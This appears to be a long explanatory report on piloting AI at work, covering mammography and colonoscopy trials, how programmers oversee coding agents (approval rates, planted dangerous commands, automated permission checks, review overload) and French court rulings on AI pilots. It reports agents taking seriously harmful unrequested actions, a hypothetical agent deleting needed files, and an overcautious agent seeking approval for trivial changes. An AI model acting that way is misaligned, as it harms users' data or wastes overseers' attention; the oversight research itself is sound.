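Reading old images in a laboratory leaves out much of the job, such as interruptions and the prospect of telling a patient bad news. Hospitals therefore often try a system on a small scale in real care before a large trial. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, lists what researchers should report about these early studies. It treats clinicians as subjects of the study alongside patients.

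Under the guideline, researchers should say who the users were, how they recruited them and what training they gave them. They should describe when in their work the users saw the system's output, and who made the final decision and how. They should also report how much the users used the system and whether they used it as intended, how often they agreed with it, why they departed from its recommendations and when it changed their minds. The report should also cover how easy the system was to use and how users' performance changed as they got used to it.

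Without these details, a second hospital can't tell whether it is copying how the first hospital used the AI or only buying the same software. If the first hospital's users were specialists who examined the patient before opening the AI's report, its results may not hold for junior doctors who open the report first. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no pass mark, so a study could comply fully even if it reported that the doctors accepted every wrong recommendation.

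### One radiologist or two

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in breast screening. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, sort the mammograms by risk, or assist the radiologist during reading. The Swedish MASAI trial compared two whole arrangements in routine screening. It randomly assigned women either to a combination of sorting and assistance or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

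In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas.

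| Step | Who decided in the AI group |
|---|---|
| One reading or two | The AI's score, using a limit the researchers had set |
| First judgement of the image | A radiologist, who could see the score but not the marks |
| Judgement after turning on the marks | The same radiologist |
| Second reading, for a score of 10 | Another radiologist, who could see the first one's assessment |
| Difficult cases | Two radiologists together, if a reader asked for a meeting |
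| Recall for further tests | The radiologists, with an instruction for the riskiest 1 per cent |

Radiologists had formal authority over every recall, but the AI's score determined how many of them looked at each woman's mammogram. For about nine in ten women, the score led to only one radiologist reading the images. That radiologist could ask for a meeting if she had doubts, but if she noticed nothing, no colleague would look at the mammogram.

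The radiologists also had limited discretion over the riskiest 1 per cent of women, whom they were instructed to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Allegheny County's mandatory marks similarly made action the default. One per cent of the AI group is about 530 women, and there were 1,110 recalls in total, so the instruction could account for a sizeable share of the recalls.

Other precautions protected the radiologists' own judgement. They read each image before turning on the marks, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. But the AI's score was visible from the start, so their first judgement was not fully independent of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went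 to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human readings independent of the AI, but the AI is then an extra reader rather than a replacement for a radiologist.

### More cancers with fewer readings

The researchers had planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They had decided beforehand that the AI group had to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. It had 6.1, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, or within two years of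 a woman's last screening.

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

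In the AI group, the radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. They recalled 772 women who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 765 in the other group, so they did not find the extra cancers simply by recalling more people.

These figures are for the arrangement as a whole. No group had one radiologist without AI, or two radiologists with AI for every woman, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its sorting. The sorting may have changed how radiologists read, since a list with many more cancers than usual can unconsciously change how readily a reader suspects cancer. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for. The researchers didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI's errors, so a hospital can't infer from MASAI that a single reader would catch a cancer the AI had scored as low-risk.

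A higher detection rate doesn't establish that a screening programme misses fewer cancers, because nobody knows at the time which women with clear results have cancer. The researchers therefore made interval cancers the main measure. They wanted to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more under the AI arrangement. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This met the standard but did not establish that the arrangement reduces interval cancers. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* paper still describes the results as confirming a role for AI in future screening.

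The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355. Chance could explain some of this difference, since random assignment doesn't make two groups identical. The rest must be cancers that radiologists found earlier than they otherwise would have, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, because the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive early form did not increase. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre.

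### Colonoscopies without the AI

The MASAI radiologists always had the AI available when reading for the AI group, so the trial provides little evidence of how well they would read if it broke down after years of use. The best-known evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

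In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, when the doctors were using AI for other patients, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). If the fall of 6 percentage points reflects a loss of skill, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI.

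The study was observational, so other explanations for the fall are possible. Sánchez mentions that the mix of patients or the season may have affected the results, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on detection figures, also urges caution. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

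The reported 95 per cent interval for the fall, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, matches one calculated by treating every colonoscopy as independent. That assumption is doubtful because only 19 doctors performed them. As in the claims test, differences between individuals could make the true uncertainty greater.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

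| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors might therefore become less vigilant while they use AI regularly, then recover once they stop. That would be reassuring about their long-term skills, but would do little for patients examined on a day when the system fails.

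The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of them found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and three found more. The inexperienced doctors gained practice over the roughly year and a half between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

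Trainees may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had learnt with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had learnt without it, though they studied only six doctors. The French engine inspectors feared the opposite for newcomers who had never had to find the right document themselves. My guess is that the difference arises because an AI that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, while an inspector who receives a link gets no practice in searching. None of these colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months and then tested both groups unaided.

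### What a company can copy

An ordinary company can run a silent trial as SickKids did, if the tool gets its data through the same connection it will use after launch. A test on neatly exported files would have missed both the file format problem in Toronto and the false zeros in Allegheny County. The company should look at individual outputs as well as averages, check both separately for each customer group that matters, and flag any group too small to judge.

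A claims office can also copy several details of MASAI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to determine which group they would read for, so they couldn't choose the easier work. The AI failed to process the mammograms of 342 women, who got the usual two readings instead. The office could likewise send a file to ordinary handling if the tool fails. Measuring skill takes longer. The office would record how well staff work unaided before the launch, then have them do a few cases without the tool every month. Those cases would not count in their appraisals.

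Verified outcomes are harder for an insurer to obtain. In Sweden, tissue samples confirmed the cancers, and a regional registry helped researchers find them, including those that appeared long after screening. An insurer has no such registry and would have to pay experienced staff to re-examine a sample of claims. If handlers decide one claim in ten wrongly, ruling out a 20 per cent increase in that error rate by the usual statistical standards takes about 3,500 re-examined claims in each group. Few companies could afford that, and a smaller audit may detect only a large increase.

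Medical trials also have someone outside the project who can refuse permission. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved MASAI and did not require written consent, but the invitations told women about the trial, and 172 of them opted out. According to the orthopaedic guide, American hospitals must ask their ethics board whether a model counts as a medical device, even for a silent trial. In a company, the manager who wants the tool often designs the test, chooses the pass mark and reads the results. The company could let people outside the project, including staff representatives, set the pass mark and stop the trial. These people would still lack the legal independence of an ethics authority, and customers could opt out only if the company let them.

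## Programmers who approve the work of AI agents

Unlike the AI in the hospital trials, which marked images and left the next step to a doctor, a coding agent itself changes files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer's job is to allow, stop or check what it does. If she has to approve every step, she may give more approvals in a morning than a claims handler gives in a week.

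### Three places for the human check

Suppose the insurer's claims tool leaves plumbers' invoices out of its summaries, and a programmer asks an agent to fix this. The agent searches the code and proposes a plan. Once she agrees, it edits several files, runs the automated tests and corrects its edits if a test fails. It then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before anyone merges them into the shared code. The agent stops at set points along the way to ask for permission. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and command.

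The programmer can approve each action, review the finished change, or watch the agent work and interrupt it. Suppose the agent makes two mistakes on this job. It tries to make room for test data by deleting a folder of old photographs that are still needed for open claims. Its fix also makes the tool read only the first invoice on each claim.

If she approves each action, she has a chance to stop the deletion before it happens. But she is less likely to notice the fault in the fix, because she sees a series of small edits that each look reasonable. If she only reviews the finished change, she may well find the fault, but the photographs are already gone, and the pull request doesn't show this because it lists only changes to the code. If she watches and interrupts, she can halt a job that has been going wrong for ten minutes, but she is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a second. In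 Feng and colleagues' list of five roles, approving actions makes her an approver, and watching makes her something close to an observer.

Some teams now let agents run when nobody is there to approve their actions. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. He could review the code afterward, but only automatic controls could have stopped a bad command during the night.

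### How seventeen developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All of the developers used agents for work at least once a week, and most used them daily. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before starting a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. They then planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent ran, they could monitor it, and afterwards they reviewed what it had produced. These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a task. But they show how much control people can exercise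 before the agent acts, and a count of approvals would include none of it.

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, probably because their tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. Those who did notice an agent going wrong found it hard to redirect. One said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

The programmers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on his understanding of the code when making decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the programmers hadn't written the code themselves, and each time the agent corrected something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts.

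To save time, the programmers used four shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the changes for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, for example, released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed.

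The faulty invoice fix could get past all of these shortcuts. The instruction in the plan, "include invoices in the summary", is right. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may pass because it used only claims with a single invoice. The code looks tidy, and a second agent might make the same assumption about invoices as the first. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and a busy developer probably could not do without them. But their reliability depends on the independent information behind them. One developer suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and then treat the code as a black box. This would leave people in charge of what the software has to do, provided somebody thinks to test a claim with two invoices.

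The interviews can't show how many faults got through. The interviewees were also heavy users at well-equipped companies, and most of their tasks at the time were short.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

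Many users also let the agent work without asking for approval. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to a summary by Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

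Programmers who switch off approval prompts may have moved their supervision from single actions to exceptions, or they may have been clicking "yes" out of habit, without looking, and found that the prompts only slowed them down. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* leans towards the first explanation, describing experienced users who let the agent work and step in when something seems unusual.

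The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A user who is asked to approve a bad action can refuse it, but a user on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise as people switch to automatic approval even if they objected no more often. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

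The approval rate is as hard to interpret as the insurer's override rate. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do look more closely at some things. That fits the second reading, because a user's knowledge of the job is most useful when judging a plan. But a user who studies the plan and then approves every command by reflex would produce the same two figures.

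Anthropic tested the reflex directly by hiring 1,053 testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

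Anthropic tested the same commands with "auto mode", in which a separate automated check allows or blocks each action instead of the user. The check blocked 937 commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so having a person review those as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

These results support the first reading for this group, but the testers did not have their own projects at risk. An engineer who could lose a week's work might check more carefully. The decline within sessions may also be partly an illusion, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. The comparison with the check leaves out the check's false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic also had a commercial interest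 in the result. It was making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and it says business customers who adopt the mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests.

The company's data from real use are harder to interpret. Of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and these figures do not measure how often such actions occurred across all sessions.

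To tell whether experienced programmers supervise by exception or approve out of habit, a firm would have to observe them on their own projects. Those who supervise by exception should spend longer on risky requests than on routine ones, refuse most planted dangerous commands, and interrupt mostly on turns that a later inspection finds had gone wrong. Those who approve out of habit will accept a deletion as fast as they accept a search. The same person may do both, reviewing plans carefully but approving commands out of habit, and so could still approve a command that deletes photographs.

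### Twice the output and less human review

Agents that rarely stop for permission produce more finished changes, which someone has to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

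| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, though not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of about 1.5. Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

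The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the number of such readings is unlikely to have doubled.

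The change is larger in absolute numbers than the percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with comments from people rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but far more code received no human review.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that quality held up, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, and fewer people were looking. The researchers had no data on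 failures in service or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. This suggests that reviewers were no less careful with AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result from 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. AI-written changes typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points below that of other changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate was much lower for people running fleets of agents, below 30 per cent by one measure and about 40 by another, though it had been only about 50 per cent for the same kind of contributor before such agents were in use.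 Review therefore seems to become less common mainly where one person submits a great many changes.

In open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little or no ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

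### Thirty seconds for each request

A firm can work out beforehand whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose one programmer runs eight agents, each of which makes 15 permission requests an hour. She gets 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only 20 an hour, or one request in six. To check every request, the firm would need six people for the eight agents, or a limit of one agent per programmer.

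In ten hours, the agents make 1,200 requests. Suppose 30 are harmful. If the programmer glances at every request and does as well as Anthropic's testers, she stops about four harmful ones. If she instead checks 200 at random more carefully and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones among them, she still stops about four, because only about five of the 30 are in her sample. Checking more carefully therefore doesn't help her stop more harmful requests if she has to choose which ones to check at random.

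Now suppose an automated check selects the 200 requests she reviews, including 27 of the 30 harmful ones, and she stops about 22. The selection helps much more than her diligence does, but the check alone now decides the other 1,000 requests, including three harmful ones that nobody sees. Blocking all 200 would stop 27 harmful actions, about five more than she does, so her main contribution is now releasing the 173 sound requests that the check held back. If she releases requests too freely, the firm would do better to block all 200 without her review.

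If she reviews only finished changes and each agent completes one pull request an hour, she has seven and a half minutes for each. That may be enough for a 60-line change in code she knows well, but a review at that stage can't stop commands the agents have already run.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more than a lack of time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper draws on the interviews with the 17 developers, which Passi also worked on.

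The argument starts from how agents present their work. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations, in whatever form the system produces them. She gets tired and starts approving by default. Because the agent does the underlying work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse over time at recognising what is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the operator has to take over in the hardest cases after losing practice on the easy ones.

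Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour such summaries, which would make it even easier to approve work without thinking.

They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that use them.

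| Remedy | What it could mean for programmers |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Write down what the change should do before opening the agent's plan |
| Batch review | Judge a complete piece of work instead of each command |
| Planted errors | Take a break or retrain after missing them |
| Rotation and breaks | Alternate between overseeing agents and other work |
| Practice without AI | Regularly write and repair code unaided |
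| Separate roles | Leave approval to someone who gains nothing from it |

Some of these measures work against each other. Adding friction to each of 120 requests an hour would only make people click faster, so a firm has to reduce the number of requests first. Mitchell and colleagues also want to track how long people take to approve requests and how often they disagree, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

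The most serious objection is that people will adapt, as they learnt to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is unfolding, and that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. This explains why adapting may be hard but doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Their evidence for lasting damage comes largely from other kinds of work and from people's own reports, and the colonoscopy studies, which measured performance directly, had conflicting results. The evidence from the company that doubled its output is also inconclusive. Its reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, but they may have been short of time rather than less capable. If so, the firm needs more reviewers or fewer pull requests, and unaided practice would make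 the shortage worse.

A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person doesn't read explanations either. A third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to achieve it if those people prefer agreeable answers.

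Anthropic's experiment suggests that a firm might protect itself better by improving the automated check than by looking after the person who approves the work. The two aims are compatible up to a point, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for whatever needs no judgement, such as spotting a clearly dangerous command. The experiment did not test whether an automated check would catch a harmless command that served the wrong purpose.

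### Who caught the errors at an X-ray laboratory

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare count of the errors that a person and a group of agents caught in the same job. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, one scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents that used an intense X-ray beam to map thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent passed the work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next place to measure and plotted the results. The three experiments took more than 50 hours in total.

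The system kept every message, and the researchers used an AI model to trace who had made, caught and repaired each error.

| Errors caught by | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| The lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| The specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| All | 87 | 162 | 143 |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15 per cent. The 392 include only errors that someone caught, so this share doesn't show how many everyone missed. It also counts a trivial slip the same as a spoiled measurement. In about a third or more of the cases, the only thing to correct was a mistaken statement.

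The kinds of errors the scientist caught are more informative than their number. The agents found many problems in code and logs, while the scientist noticed when results made no physical sense. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to measure at points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist noticed on the map that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. A specialist agent then found the fault in the program. On other occasions, the scientist saw that measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure, or that the analysis had assigned a direction to places with no real signal.

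This fits the idea of supervision by exception, but the scientist needed something suitable to look at. One agent's job was to draw live maps, and a scientist who saw only permission requests would not have found the grid. The agent running the instrument was so cautious that it asked before slightly changing a sample's name. Requests like that take up a person's attention without giving them anything worth judging.

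The scientist also kept considerable authority. Between 48 and 61 per cent of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, a higher share than for the agents' ideas, although the scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text. But there was only one scientist, at one instrument, and an AI model did the counting. Two models from another company confirmed 84 and 79 per cent of the traced corrections, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. The broad division of labour is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

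### Testing one approval rule against another

A firm could compare two rules for three months. Under the first, programmers approve every file change and command. Under the second, an automated check allows routine actions, and programmers decide only on deletions, actions outside the project and anything that affects live systems. Colleagues review pull requests the same way under both rules. The firm should assign whole teams at random, because the second rule will probably produce more pull requests, which in a mixed team would give people under the first rule more to review. It should also spread experienced users evenly between the rules, since they approve differently from new ones.

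The number of agents per person has to stay the same in both groups. A programmer who gets fewer requests will be tempted to start more agents. If she goes from two to eight, the firm can't tell whether the rule or the extra load changed the results. The firm could test eight agents in a third group.

The firm should plant two kinds of errors in both groups' work. It can replace the text of a request with a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did. Under the second rule, the command should go through the automated check first, and the firm should record whether the check or the programmer stopped it. The firm should also plant faults in finished changes, such as the fix that reads only one invoice, and prevent anyone from merging them. Without faults in finished changes, the firm might choose a rule that stops more deletions but leaves reviewers too busy to read the code. As in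 the claims test, staff should know that some errors are planted.

The firm needs about 120 planted commands in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 per cent in the share of dangerous commands stopped, if every decision is independent. If each programmer sees five, and one person's decisions are as closely related as in the claims test, it needs about 220 per group, or 44 programmers. Assigning whole teams to each group raises the number further, because colleagues pick up each other's habits. A smaller firm could still repeat the planted commands over several months to see whether the share stopped declines.

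The firm should also record how many sound actions the check or the programmer blocked, the time spent on requests, and the share of pull requests that a person commented on. It might decide beforehand to adopt the second rule only if, under it, no fewer dangerous commands are stopped and reviewers find no fewer of the planted faults than under the first. If the second rule stops enough dangerous commands but reviewers find fewer faults, the firm could keep the automated check and limit how many pull requests each person may submit in a day.

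## European law on staff pilots and human overseers

In France, a court may decide that a firm comparing two ways of working with AI for three months is introducing a new technology, even if the firm considers it only a test. The firm then has to stop until its works council has given an opinion. European law requires some AI systems to have a competent human overseer, but it doesn't specify how many errors that person must catch.

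### A pilot that a court stopped

In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must inform and consult the works council (*comité social et économique*), which represents the staff, before introducing new technologies. The employer must wait for the council's opinion but can go ahead even if it is negative.

In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to deploy several applications that used AI. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a law firm's account of the case, the council repeatedly asked to be consulted, and management replied that informing it was enough. The council sued in June. Management opened a consultation in September, but the council went back to court in November, saying the company had started using the tools without waiting for its opinion.

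The company argued that it was only testing the tools. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, rejected this argument. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), an employment-law journal, explains that all the staff concerned were using the tools at least partly, and in real conditions. The court accepted that a company may need "a simple experiment" to work out a proposal, but it considered this pilot "a first implementation". It suspended the tools until the consultation was over, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for non-compliance, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages.

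A Paris court had made the same distinction in January 2024. The company in that case was testing a platform on which staff recorded the time they spent on each task, and it could compare those times with a standard time. The judge said that a preliminary study needs no consultation, but found that the company had already decided to introduce a new system of this kind. The trial, though temporary, was therefore a step in carrying out that decision.

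### Later rulings

Both orders came from urgent proceedings, and other courts have since had to decide what counts as a test.

| Court | What staff were using | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at trade magazines | Suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | A platform for generative AI, open to about 800 staff | Suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a human-resources chatbot | Allowed |
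| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs for recording skills and producing CVs | Suspended |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365, for volunteers, for four months | Allowed |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Suspended |

The two Paris decisions of September 2025 concerned the public broadcaster France Télévisions. The broadcaster argued that nobody had to use the platform and that staff were already using such tools on their own. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), replied that a new technology only has to be capable of affecting workers' situation. It listed a loss of autonomy, initiative or reflection among the possible effects of AI. The court allowed the chatbot because the council had given an opinion on the first version in 2022 and the new one mainly added topics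 and documents.

The chatbot had also changed from an older language technology to a large language model. The judge noted that the first version had answered about 85 per cent of questions correctly, so the risk of wrong answers was not new. That may settle the legal question, but an employer should still repeat its tests with staff after such a change, because a fluent wrong answer about parental leave may be harder to recognise than a clumsy one.

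The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), looked mainly at how the employer would use the software. The IT company CS Group was replacing a program that already used AI, and the replacements did not seem to do much more. But only two business units had used the old program, whereas everyone would use the new ones, and managers planned to use the data in annual appraisals for the first time. These changes in use required a consultation, even though the functions were largely the same.

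The Copilot ruling is the most useful one for employers who want to run a test first. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the court's reasons were that the trial was short and voluntary, the company had not yet decided to deploy the tool, and Copilot was not tied to particular tasks or jobs. The council had based its case on a major change to working conditions rather than the introduction of a new technology. CMS thinks the council would have lost on either ground, but the Court of Appeal's judgment three months later makes that less certain. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the appeal judges held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and that it did not matter that some staff had already been using AI on their own initiative.

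CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, by the law professor Grégoire Loiseau, criticises the France Télévisions ruling for requiring a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. He points out that some staff had been using the platform for months, long enough to identify any effects on them. This is a reasonable criticism of the judge, but the broadcaster could also have used those months to measure the effects on its 800 users' work and brought the figures to the hearing.

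### Why a better test is more likely to need a consultation

The Copilot trial may have escaped consultation partly because of features that make a trial less informative. Volunteers tend to like the tool more than their colleagues do, so their results may not apply to everyone else. When staff can use a tool for anything they like, researchers get few comparable cases. Four months may also be too short to show whether people become less careful.

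A long randomised pilot on real work avoids these problems, but it may look to a court much like the first stage of a rollout. The number of users seems to have mattered a lot to the Nanterre court, and Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* notes that the court's order does not settle which rules apply to a very limited test.

Even a small pilot can lead to a lawsuit. In 2026 the game company Amplitude Studios began testing GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, with about ten people. STJV (2026), a union of video-game workers, says management only informed the works council and would negotiate on AI only if the pilot continued. The union took the company to court, arguing that the law required management to suspend the decision during negotiations. This is the union's account, and the dispute is about negotiating with a union rather than consulting a council.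 The council had also learnt that the company had already built a production tool with Claude Code without telling council members. Ten users may be few enough for a test, but staff are unlikely to believe that a company is still deciding whether to use AI if it has already gone ahead elsewhere.

An employer that wants good evidence should therefore usually consult before the pilot. Mondaq expects this to delay a project by a month, or by two if the council appoints an expert. The employer can use the time to agree with the council on which errors to plant, how many of them staff should catch and what result would stop the project. The council can then give its opinion on a specific plan. If the employer consults after the pilot, managers may already have announced its success.

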